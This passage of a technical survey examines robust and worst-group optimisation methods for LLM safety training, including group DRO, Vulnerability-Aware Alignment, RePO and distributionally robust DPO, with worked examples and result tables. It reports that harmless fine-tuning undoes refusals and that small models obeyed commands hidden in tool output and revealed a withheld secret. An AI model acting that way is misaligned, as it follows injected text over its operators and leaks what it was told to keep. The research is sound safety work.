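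Quotation, negation and reported speech cause a different problem, because they can keep the words of a request while changing the right response. Someone who asks a model to translate a threatening letter is not asking it to threaten anyone. If a developer grouped that request with a request to write a threat, as two wordings of the same intent, an invariance penalty would train the model to respond to both in the same way.

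*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) introduces a small benchmark of 18 prompts, mostly in contrasting pairs, to test whether models notice such distinctions. In one pair, the model must classify a quoted command to output a colour word in one prompt and obey the same command in the other. Three small open models handled both prompts correctly in the pairs on quotation, negation and commands inside a web page. None did so in the pair on commands inside a tool's output, and all three revealed a secret word despite a rule in the prompt to withhold it.

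The prompts use colour words and invented secrets in place of harmful content, so these results do not show whether models over-refuse. A model that correctly classifies a quoted command about colours might still refuse to translate a quoted threat. Reynolds also found automatic scoring unreliable. A language model judge caught only three of seven rule violations, even though its instructions included the expected behaviour for each prompt. A developer who adds quoted or negated requests as groups would therefore need people to check at least a sample of the labels.

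## Inferred vulnerability as groups: examples a model forgets first

Developers can group prompts by language, harm category or wording before training starts. They can instead group examples by how a model behaves on them, such as whether it gets them wrong or how soon it forgets them. These groups need no human labels and are tied directly to the model's failures. But an example can be hard for a model for several reasons, including a faulty label, and developers can't tell which reason applies from the model's mistakes alone.

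*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups safety examples by how easily later training makes a model forget them, then applies group DRO to the groups. None of the studies of languages, harm categories and wordings described above applied group DRO to safety data.

### How later fine-tuning undoes safety training

Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, training their model further on examples that a customer uploads. This can make the model stop refusing harmful requests even when every example is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 trained with DPO gave no harmful answers to HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. After further training on 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, its attack success rate was 66.96%. With 5,000 instructions, it was 67.88%.

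When a company trains its model for safety, it doesn't know what customers will upload later, so Chen and colleagues try to make the safety training itself harder to undo.

### Counting how often a model forgets an example

The researchers fine-tune a model that has already had safety training, and check its answers to the safety prompts at T points along the way. Let H_i(t) be 1 if the answer to prompt i is harmful at checkpoint t and 0 if it is safe, with t = 0 before fine-tuning. The forgetting count is

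F_i = number of checkpoints t from 1 to T at which H_i(t) > H_i(0).

An example is vulnerable if its count is above zero and invulnerable otherwise. The table applies this rule to four invented prompts with four checkpoints each.

| | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | Count | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Safe at all four | 0 | Invulnerable |
| B | Safe | Harmful at one | 1 | Vulnerable |
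| C | Safe | Harmful at all four | 4 | Vulnerable |
| D | Harmful | Harmful at all four | 0 | Invulnerable |

B and C share a group although B failed only once, perhaps by chance. D is the worst case, but the count misses it because an answer that starts out harmful can't become more harmful. If safety training had failed on a whole language from the start, every example in that language would be in the invulnerable group. A developer can use the count to find safe behaviour that is fragile, but has to look for missing safe behaviour separately.

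Since the real customer data are unknown, Chen and colleagues use a proxy, Alpaca instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples. The proxy works only if a model forgets much the same examples whatever the customer uploads. To check this, they fine-tuned a model on a sentiment task with 0%, 10% and 20% harmful data, and on three different tasks with 10%. The sets of forgotten examples overlapped substantially in both comparisons.

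The overlap figure can make the sets seem more alike than they are, because the researchers divide the number of shared examples by the size of the smallest set. The model forgot about twice as many examples with harmful data as without, so at most about half of the examples forgotten with harmful data were also forgotten without it.

Other research on preference training suggests that how hard an example is to learn depends partly on the example itself. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different samples of the data. The models learned to rank the answers to some test prompts before others, and the order of the 300 prompts was much the same each time.

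### Training against a small change in the parameters

Chen and colleagues found that vulnerable examples are more sensitive to changes in the model's parameters. Fine-tuning inevitably changes the parameters, so the method prepares for this by adding a second loss, measured after a small harmful change. For group i with mean loss ℓ_i, the quantity to minimise is

f_i(θ) = (1 − λ) · ℓ_i(θ) + λ · ℓ_i(θ + ε_i),

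where

ε_i = α · ∇ℓ_i(θ) / ‖∇ℓ_i(θ)‖.

The gradient ∇ℓ_i points in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest, and α sets the length of the step, so each group gets its own perturbation. The factor λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns safe answers before it learns to keep them. The losses in the next table are invented.

| | Vulnerable | Invulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.25 | 0.20 |
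| Loss after the perturbation | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| f with λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| f with λ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| f with λ = 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The model has learned both groups, so their ordinary losses hardly differ, and a difference between the groups appears only under the perturbation. With the ordinary losses, there would be little basis for group DRO to weight one group more than the other, as Sagawa and colleagues found with networks that fitted their training data perfectly.

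The last part of the method is an adversarial sampler, which replaces the group weights with probabilities. At each step, the sampler uses these probabilities to pick one of the two groups at random, the model trains on examples from that group, and the sampler raises the group's probability by the exponential rule of group DRO. Since each step gives the loss of only one group, the sampler divides that loss by the group's current probability to compensate for groups that are picked less often. For example, it multiplies the loss of a group picked a quarter of the time by four.

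With the extra loss, safety training takes about 1.5 times as much compute as usual. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it took less than an hour on four graphics processors.

### Results after fine-tuning on four tasks

Chen and colleagues safety-trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on four tasks, with 1,000 examples per task (700 for general instructions), 10% of them harmful. The table gives the attack success rate (%) on 1,000 new harmful prompts, as judged by a moderation model. RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster are earlier defences that also act during safety training.

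| | Sentiment (SST-2) | News topics | School maths | General instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| RepNoise | 27.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Booster | 25.9 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Vulnerability-Aware Alignment | 20.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 |

The method had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every task, and mean performance on the customers' tasks stayed about the same (56.8% against 56.2%). It also lowered the rate from 23.1% to 12.4% when the sentiment data contained no harmful examples. But with 10% harmful data, the model still answered about a quarter of harmful requests harmfully.

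### How much of the gain comes from the groups

The full method combines perturbation, groups and adaptive sampling. Chen and colleagues removed or replaced parts of it and measured the attack success rate after fine-tuning on SST-2.

| | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9 |
| Method without groups | 26.4 |
| Full method | 20.0 |
| Full method, 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1 |
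| Fixed sampling by inverse group frequency | 28.6 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3 |
| Invulnerable group only | 34.0 |

About half of the 12.9-point improvement remains without any groups, and the other half comes from using the groups with their adaptive sampler. With fixed sampling, the same groups did slightly worse than no groups, so they helped only with a good rule for weighting them. Training on the vulnerable examples alone lost most of the benefit, which suggests that easy examples are also necessary.

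These are average rates over all test prompts. A mean fall of 9.7 points could come from ten types of harm each improving by 9.7 points, or from nine improving by 11 and one getting worse by 2. Chen and colleagues don't report the rate for the worst type of harm, or for new prompts that resemble the vulnerable examples. The experiment therefore supports group DRO as a way to improve average safety after fine-tuning, but doesn't show whether it protects the worst group. They also didn't test for over-refusal, although the safety data contained only harmful prompts.

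The swapping test covers only random grouping errors, which are mild. If random swaps replaced a tenth of the vulnerable group in the example above with invulnerable examples, the group's perturbed loss would fall from 0.85 to about 0.80. That is still far above the other group's 0.30, so the sampler would favour the same group. The measured difference of 1.1 points could also be chance, since a rate near 20% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. For example, if the proxy data never disturbed the model's behaviour in Swahili, all the Swahili examples would be in the invulnerable group.

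Chen and colleagues also reused the groups from Llama to train Qwen2.5-7B. After five passes through the sentiment data, the attack success rate was 22.1%, compared with 33.1% after ordinary safety training. They conclude that the same examples are vulnerable in both models. However, they did not test their method on Qwen without groups, or with groups based on Qwen's own forgetting. The perturbation alone gave half of the benefit on Llama, and it may explain much of the improvement on Qwen too.

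### Upweighting a first model's errors

The vulnerable group may mix many different failures, but experiments with image and text classifiers suggest that a mixed group can still be useful. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, infer what to upweight from a model's mistakes:

1. Train a first model on the average objective, and stop before it memorises the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong, called the error set.
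3. Train a second model in which each example from the error set appears several times per pass and every other example once.

They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups tend to go with the label "toxic". The table gives worst-group accuracy and the share of the error set that came from the worst group, both as percentages. They chose every method's settings for worst-group accuracy, so ordinary training does better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' results.

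| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO with true groups | Worst group's share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 9.4 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 7.8 |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO without any group labels in the training set. The worst group made up at most a fifth of each error set, but that was still 2 to 16 times its share of the training set, which was about 1%.

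The mix of groups in the error set mattered more than the particular examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced each Waterbirds photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. It fell by 6 points when they removed all the waterbirds on water, even though these birds appear against their usual background. Waterbirds are rare in the dataset, so training the second model on more of them helps, whatever the background.

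The method still needs group labels in the validation set. Choosing the settings by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. However, a small number of labels can be enough. On Waterbirds 119 labelled photographs were enough, and on CelebA 993 were. A developer who infers groups from forgetting would also need some validation prompts labelled by language or type of harm, both to choose settings and to check whether the model has got worse on any of these groups.

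### Groups that change during training

Both methods fix their groups before the final training run. A model's weaknesses change as it learns, so updating the groups seems better in principle, but frequent updates can make training unstable. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set every 10 or 20 passes through Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. Updating every 50 passes gave 88.6%, slightly above the result with a fixed set.

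*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes a way to stabilize groups that change during training. For each mathematics problem, the method tracks how often at least one of the model's eight attempts succeeds, averaged over recent visits. It sorts the problems into ten bins by this rate and moves a problem to another bin only when its rate crosses the boundary by a margin. Each bin's weight depends on a running average of its loss, so a single unlucky batch has little effect.

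For three Qwen3 models, the share of benchmark problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7%, from 56.3% to 63.7% and from 62.0% to 67.6%. A separate version produced similar gains by leaving the weights alone and varying the number of answers sampled per problem. In theory, this number should be proportional to the square root of the variance in a bin's training signal, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many answers.

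These are also averages, and difficulty bins can't provide a meaningful worst-group score. By definition, the model solves fewer than 10% of the problems in the lowest bin, and a problem leaves the bin once the model does well enough on it, so the bin's score stays low however good the model becomes. Only fixed groups can show whether the worst case has improved. A small study on the MATH benchmark did report worst-group accuracy, which rose from 33.9% to 39.6%, compared with 37.7% for a version of group DRO based on classes.

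For much of training, the weights also favoured problems that the model sometimes solved over those it never solved. One likely reason is that the underlying method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, reinforces only above-average answers, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer is wrong. Difficulty bins for safety would have the same limit. If a model never answers a request safely, giving that request more weight doesn't help, because there is no safe answer to reinforce until the developer writes one.

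### Starting with the easy examples

The easy-to-hard curriculum of Kumar and colleagues has no worst-case objective. It ranks the pairs by a score that compares the starting model's answer ŷ with the safe and the unsafe answer:

m = cos(e(ŷ), e(y_safe)) − cos(e(ŷ), e(y_unsafe)).

The function e turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how similar two such lists are. A high m means the pair is easy, because the model already answers much as it should. The method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, divides them into three stages and replaces the frozen reference model in the DPO loss after each stage. Within a stage, the pool of pairs grows roughly with the square root of the time elapsed, so half the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage. The easiest pairs in each stage therefore get the most training, which is the opposite of what group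 DRO would do.

Averaged over three models and three test sets, the attack success rate was 23.5% after ordinary DPO and 9.9% after the full curriculum. A fixed order from easy to hard lowered it to only about 19%, and the growing pool alone to about 14%. Categories with little training data benefited most. Their combined rate fell to 7.5%, and their gap to the larger categories shrank from 13.2 to 3.1 points. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the curriculum with group DRO, so it is unclear which would help the worst category more.

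Gao and colleagues recommend leaving out the hardest examples. They trained models on half of a general preference dataset, measured the DPO loss on the other half, and counted the examples with the highest losses as the most difficult. Four models gave better answers after training on the easiest 50% or 60% of examples than after training on all of them. The order of the remaining examples made little difference once the hard ones were removed.

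Kumar and colleagues got better results by ordering the pairs and keeping the hard ones, but they had first removed the many faulty pairs, and they measured safety instead of general quality. Model size also matters. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A small model may be unable to learn some of the examples that a worst-group objective weights most.

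The strength of the weighting needs to be chosen carefully for the same reason. *BalDRO* (2026) applies robust optimisation to unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a model. Focusing too strongly on the hardest examples made the unlearning worse. The method also worked best when it reweighted only the loss on the material to be forgotten.

### Hard examples with faulty labels

An example can also be hard because its label is wrong. Kumar and colleagues print a pair from the HH-RLHF dataset in which a user asks for a senator's home address. The preferred answer begins with "Sure", and the rejected answer is a polite refusal. A model that has learned not to reveal private addresses will have a high loss on this pair. A method that upweights high losses would train the model harder to prefer the wrong answer.

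To test whether faulty labels explained why some examples were hard, Gao and colleagues reversed the preferences in the hardest 40% of the data. This did not help, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But reversing every label in a set reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them were wrong. If 30% of the hard examples had faulty labels, reversing them all would raise the share to 70%. The test therefore does not rule out many faulty labels among the hard examples.

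Even a few wrong labels can outnumber the real members of a small group. Waterbirds has only 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, and reversing 2% of all the training labels at random would create about 96 errors. Most of these would be landbirds on land labeled "waterbird", so their labels and backgrounds would match those of the smallest group.

Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, try to separate real minority groups from such errors with a method called GRASP. It trains an ordinary classifier and computes the gradient of the loss for each example. For a simple classifier with two labels, this gradient is

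(p − y) · x,

where x is the list of input features, y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability of label 1. The gradient is close to zero for an example the model gets right. For one it gets wrong, the gradient is large, and its direction depends on the features. Members of a neglected group should therefore lie close together, while examples with random errors should be more scattered. GRASP treats dense clusters as groups, discards isolated points as outliers and runs group DRO on the rest.

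The researchers first tested this on 1,000 artificial data points. They scored how well each method's groups matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Reversing 5% of the labels left GRASP's score at 0.69, while the score of a method that clusters a model's internal features fell from 0.60 to 0.46. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 80% under GRASP but fell from 67% to 53% under ordinary training. These accuracies are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the worst group probably had only 15 test points.

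On Waterbirds without added errors, the inferred groups that matched the true ones best did not give the best worst-group accuracy.

| | Agreement with true groups | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary training) | | 60.8 |
| Groups from a first model's errors | 0.01 | 69.2 |
| Clusters of internal features | 0.28 | 75.2 |
| GRASP | 0.75 | 68.5 |
| True groups | 1 | 86.7 |

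The groups based on errors were almost unrelated to the true groups but still improved worst-group accuracy by more than 8 points. So a developer can't judge inferred groups only by how well they match a familiar partition, and has to train with them and measure the result. The true groups had a further advantage in this comparison because the researchers also used them to choose the settings.

Zeng and colleagues then reversed 2% of the Waterbirds labels and distorted another 3% of the images. With the true groups, worst-group accuracy fell by only about 1 point, to 85.5%. The results for the inferred groups are less reliable. For both GRASP and the clusters of internal features, the worst-group and average accuracies reported on the damaged Waterbirds data match those on CivilComments to four digits, probably because of a copying error.

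GRASP also relies on errors being scattered, but errors in safety data often follow a rule, as with the unsafe preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. Pairs with the same fault on the same subject could form a dense cluster, which GRASP would keep as a group. If the model had a high loss on that group, group DRO would give it extra weight. Developers should therefore have people read a sample of an inferred group's examples before upweighting it.

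## Every prompt as its own group

A developer who doesn't trust any way of dividing the data could treat each prompt as a separate group, so that successes on some prompts can't offset failures on others. One study found that a rule of this kind made models much safer than a limit on average harm did. Another proved that guarding against every reweighting of individual examples favours the same classifiers as ordinary training. The two results are compatible because they concern different problems with using an average.

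### How a safe answer pays for an unsafe one

Safe RLHF, a common method for training with a cost model, limits the average cost. The cost model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number C(x, y), which is zero or less for a safe answer and above zero for an unsafe one. With R for the helpfulness score, training solves

maximise over π: mean of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to: mean of C(x, y) ≤ 0,

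where the KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* of two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets the limit on mean harm even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this safety compensation. A separate limit for each harm category would reduce the problem but not remove it, because both answers could fall in the same category, such as drugs.

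Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), requires C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt in the data and every answer that the model might give. To turn this into something trainable, they replace each cost with its positive part, C⁺ = max(C, 0). The two costs in the example become 0 and 5, with a mean of 2.5. Since a positive part is never below zero, the mean can be zero only if every answer is safe. The training problem is then

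minimise over π: max over λ ≥ 0 of [−mean of R + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · mean of C⁺].

If any answer is unsafe, the bracket grows without limit as λ increases, so only models with no unsafe answers can solve the problem.

### Splitting each batch

In practice, training approaches this goal gradually:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and fixed reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The algorithm splits the batch into safe answers (C ≤ 0) and unsafe ones (C > 0).
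3. For safe answers, it trains the model only to be more helpful.
4. For unsafe answers, it maximises (L_r − λ · L_c) / (1 + λ), where L_r rewards helpfulness and L_c measures harm.
5. It raises λ in proportion to the batch's mean positive cost, up to a fixed cap.

At λ = 1, helpfulness and harm count equally for an unsafe answer, apart from fixed scale factors. At λ = 15, the cap for one of the models, harm has 15/16 of the weight. Safe RLHF lowers its λ once the average cost is under the limit, which reduces the weight on harm for the remaining unsafe answers. RePO never lowers λ, but all prompts share one λ, so it doesn't single out the worst prompt the way group DRO singles out the worst group.

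Peng and colleagues compared Safe RLHF and RePO on three sets of training prompts. The average cost of Alpaca-7B's answers started above zero in the first set, near zero in the second and below zero in the third. In the third set, the model met the average limit before training, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Late in training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under RePO.

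They then tested finished models based on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, including some trained with SACPO, which applies DPO in separate stages for helpfulness and safety. The cost model scored answers to held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged answers to 100 of those prompts and to four other prompt sets, which cover hate speech, physical safety, controversial topics and malicious instructions.

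| | Mean cost | Safe according to cost model (%) | Safe according to GPT-4o (%) | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 | |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72 | 59.50 | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 | |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 | −1.20 |
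| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73 | 24.95 | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 | +0.16 |

The Llama result for Safe RLHF is a clear case of compensation, since the mean cost is far below zero but nearly a quarter of the answers are unsafe. SACPO did poorly on Llama because its mean cost never fell to the limit, not because of compensation.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the positive part. RePO also has the lowest mean cost for both models, so some of its advantage may come from stronger safety training overall. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with models that other teams had released. For Llama, they trained all the models themselves but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF. They measured helpfulness with a reward model and did not test whether the models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

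RePO also relies heavily on the cost model's zero point. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of −1, RePO treats the answer as safe and trains the model only to be more helpful there. Under a limit on average cost that the model hasn't yet met, training would still push the model somewhat toward a safer answer.

### Limits between the average and every answer

A developer could keep the limit on average cost but lower it. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and a limit of −10, and their cost model classified 93% of the trained model's answers as safe. A lower limit leaves less room for unsafe answers, but very safe answers can still offset them in the average.

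The paper's own method compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. It sorts each model's costs, subtracts the new model's cost from the starting model's at every rank, and requires the positive differences to add up to a set minimum. A developer can give more weight to the ranks with the highest costs. Seven versions with different weights produced between 88% and 97% safe answers, and the best version counted only the highest costs.

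With equal weights, this rule also permits a form of compensation. Ranks at which the new model is worse count as zero, so the model can satisfy the rule by making its safe answers safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini preferred the equal-weight version in 38.0% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and preferred Safe RLHF in 39.8%. The version that counted only the highest costs won 28.6%, lost 24.9% and tied the rest.

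### Costs that cannot go below zero

Only a safe answer with a negative cost can compensate for an unsafe one. If every safe answer has cost 0 and every unsafe one has cost 1, the mean cost is the failure rate, and a limit of zero on the mean already forbids every failure. Taking the positive part of each cost changes nothing, because max(0, 0) = 0 and max(1, 0) = 1.

In practice a developer would have to allow some failures, which gives the average a different weakness. With a limit of 5% and the 1,000 prompts from the earlier example (950 in English and 50 in Yoruba), a model could fail on every Yoruba prompt and still meet the limit. This is possible because the limit applies only to the total number of failures, not because good English answers offset the Yoruba failures.

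A bounded safety score prevents credit from building up in a similar way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, in which an answer's safety score runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. An answer that scores 0 earns no reward, however helpful it is, and no answer can score above 1 for being especially cautious. But training still adds up rewards over many prompts, so a bounded score doesn't ensure that violations are spread evenly over languages or types of harm.

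### Why reweighting single examples favours the average

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied what happens when a worst-case objective can reweight every example separately. Let r_i be the weight of example i, with an average weight of 1. The objective considers all weights that satisfy

mean of f(r_i) ≤ δ,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and δ limits how far the weights can stray from equality. The resulting uncertainty set is an f-divergence ball. For the Pearson divergence, for example, f(r) = (r − 1)².

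Their main theorem is that when errors are counted as 0 or 1, the worst-case error over the ball ranks any two classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that all classifiers with a worst-case error of 100% are tied. The worst case always moves weight from examples the classifier gets right to examples it gets wrong, and it makes no difference which of the wrong ones receive it. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the classifier's ordinary error rate.

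A formula from the same paper shows how groups change this. Let E be the overall error rate, E_g the error rate in group g and p_g the group's share of the data. If the weights must be equal within each group, then for the Pearson divergence and a moderate δ,

worst-case error = E + √δ · √(Σ_g p_g · (E_g − E)²).

The second root is the spread of error rates between groups. When every example is its own group, each E_g is either 0 or 1, so the spread is √(E · (1 − E)), which depends only on E. With larger groups, the spread also depends on how the errors are distributed among the groups.

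The next table applies the formula with δ = 0.5 to two invented models. Model A fails on all 50 Yoruba prompts and no English ones, while model B fails on 6% of the prompts in each language.

| | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Worst-case error, every prompt its own group | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| Worst-case error, two language groups | 20.4 | 6.0 |

When every prompt is its own group, the worst-case objective ranks A above B, as the average does, even though A is useless in Yoruba. When each language is a group, it ranks B above A. Adding weight to Yoruba then adds weight to all Yoruba prompts, including those that B handles correctly, so the objective can't put weight only on the prompts a model gets wrong.

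The most literal form of per-prompt worst-group training puts no limit on the weights and depends only on the worst prompt. If performance is measured in errors, this would not help choose between A and B, because any model that fails on even one prompt has a worst-prompt error of 100%.

Training uses a smooth loss instead of counting errors, and Hu and colleagues have two further results for that case. First, if the model can represent any function and the full data distribution is known, the worst-case objective leads to the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. The second result covers limited models and finite data, for tasks with a single numerical output, such as two-class classification. Any solution that worst-case training settles on is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive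 to outliers, including the mislabelled hard examples described earlier.

Experiments with linear classifiers agreed with the theory. In four datasets, the researchers merged the original classes into broader ones and used the original classes as groups. Compared with ordinary training, reweighting single examples increased the average error and the worst-case error over mixtures of groups in all four datasets. Reweighting whole groups lowered the worst-case error by 2.7 to 11.6 points but raised the average error by 4.0 to 16.7 points. The largest increase in average error was for pictures of letters, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

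Hu and colleagues conclude that the developer has to define groups based on knowledge of how the data might change. They suggest grouping examples by class, by subclass, or by the time and place of collection, since examples collected together are likely to become more or less common together.

### Why the two results do not conflict

Peng and colleagues change the penalty for each answer, while Hu and colleagues reweight the examples. Setting negative penalties to zero helps when very safe answers would otherwise offset unsafe ones. The theorem by Hu and colleagues covers errors of 0 or 1, which are never negative, so this step would change nothing there.

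The two approaches also agree when a model can satisfy the limit everywhere. If every answer is safe, the failure rate is zero and so is the worst-case error under any weights. The approaches differ when some failures remain, as they did in all of Peng and colleagues' tests, because RePO still minimises a mean, though only of positive costs. If each failure in the example has a cost of 5, the mean positive cost is 0.25 for model A and 0.30 for model B. If the models were equally helpful, A would score better under RePO, which would leave Yoruba unprotected.

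A developer could combine the two ideas by taking the positive part of each cost and then limiting its mean within each language. In the example, A's mean positive cost in Yoruba is 5, while B's is 0.30 in both languages. With a limit of 0.5 per language, B would pass and A would fail. None of the experiments described here tested this combination.

### Preference training without groups

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted DPO to guard against changes in users' preferences without any group labels. One version, KLDPO, gives preference pair i a weight proportional to

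exp((ℓ_i − mean loss) / τ),

where ℓ_i is the pair's DPO loss and τ sets how evenly the weights are spread. At τ = 0.05, a pair whose loss is 0.1 above another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. The other version, WDPO, adds a penalty when small changes to the examples themselves would change the loss sharply.

KLDPO's weights depend only on the losses, so in effect it trains with a steeper loss, as in Hu and colleagues' analysis. KLDPO could still help, because the theorem is about how classifiers rank by error rate, while Xu and colleagues judged their models by the answers the models wrote.

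They tested three kinds of shift. In a small experiment with GPT-2, the training preferences mostly favoured text expressing fear, and the test preferences moved gradually towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the shift grew, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. In the second test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated it on five scores, three of them absent from training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five. The paper presents these two sets of results as charts.

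The third test used general benchmarks that differ greatly from the training task. The table compares the percentage scores of ordinary DPO and the KLDPO setting that was best at following instructions.

| | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, DPO | 48 | 8 | 35 |
| Llama 1B, KLDPO | 56 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama 3B, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| Llama 3B, KLDPO | 74 | 19 | 35 |
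| Llama 8B, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| Llama 8B, KLDPO | 75 | 22 | 36 |

On the other three benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most 4 points. KLDPO's large gains in mathematics may partly reflect damage from ordinary DPO that it avoided, since the 8B model scored only 3% after ordinary DPO, less than the 1B model. These tests don't measure refusal of harmful requests or performance on the worst group of users, so they offer little evidence about safety in a neglected language.

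Guarding against a wide set of distributions can also require more data. Under simplifying assumptions, Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error of their robust methods shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs instead of 4. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

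Group-free weighting is less reliable in Zhu, Liu and colleagues' *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025). They added exponential weights to three methods that learn from ranked lists of answers, some written by other language models. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with reference answers from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained Mistral-7B model won.

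| | No reweighting | Exponential weights | Weights with source information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, listwise DPO | 75.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| Dialogue, RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Dialogue, LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Summaries, listwise DPO | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5 | 70.0 | 81.0 |

Exponential weights alone gained at most 1 point in three cases and lost between 7.8 and 17.2 points in the other three. The method in the last column uses classifiers to estimate how likely each answer is to come from a trusted source, and reduces the influence of examples that look unlike the trusted data. It improved on ordinary training in five of the six cases. The developer must know where the training answers came from, so this method also depends on outside information about the structure of the data.

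### Prompts outside the training set

RePO's goal covers every prompt in the training data, but a deployed model mostly receives prompts that are not in it. In the last steps of training, RePO left only a few unsafe answers per batch. On held-out prompts, the same cost model classified 3.9% of the Alpaca model's answers as unsafe, and GPT-4o classified 28% as unsafe on its more varied set. Near-perfect results in training therefore don't guarantee similar results on other prompts, though the judges and prompts both differ, so these figures can't show how much of the increase comes from unfamiliar prompts.

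Even the training prompts are not fully covered. The rule applies to every answer the model might give, but training can check only the answers the model happens to write. A prompt that produces a safe answer in training may produce a harmful one on another attempt.

High-confidence methods provide a different kind of guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. That guarantee concerns the expected cost, so a model could satisfy it and still fail often on a rare kind of prompt.

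Larger groups let a developer measure safety on new prompts. If the developer sets aside 50 random Yoruba prompts and the model handles all of them safely, the failure rate on similar Yoruba prompts is below about 6% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts, the bound falls to about 0.3%. The developer can't split a group of one prompt this way, because training on the prompt leaves nothing for an independent test, and setting it aside means training can't give it any weight.

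## Groups that mix different failures: a toxicity classifier trained on dialect groups

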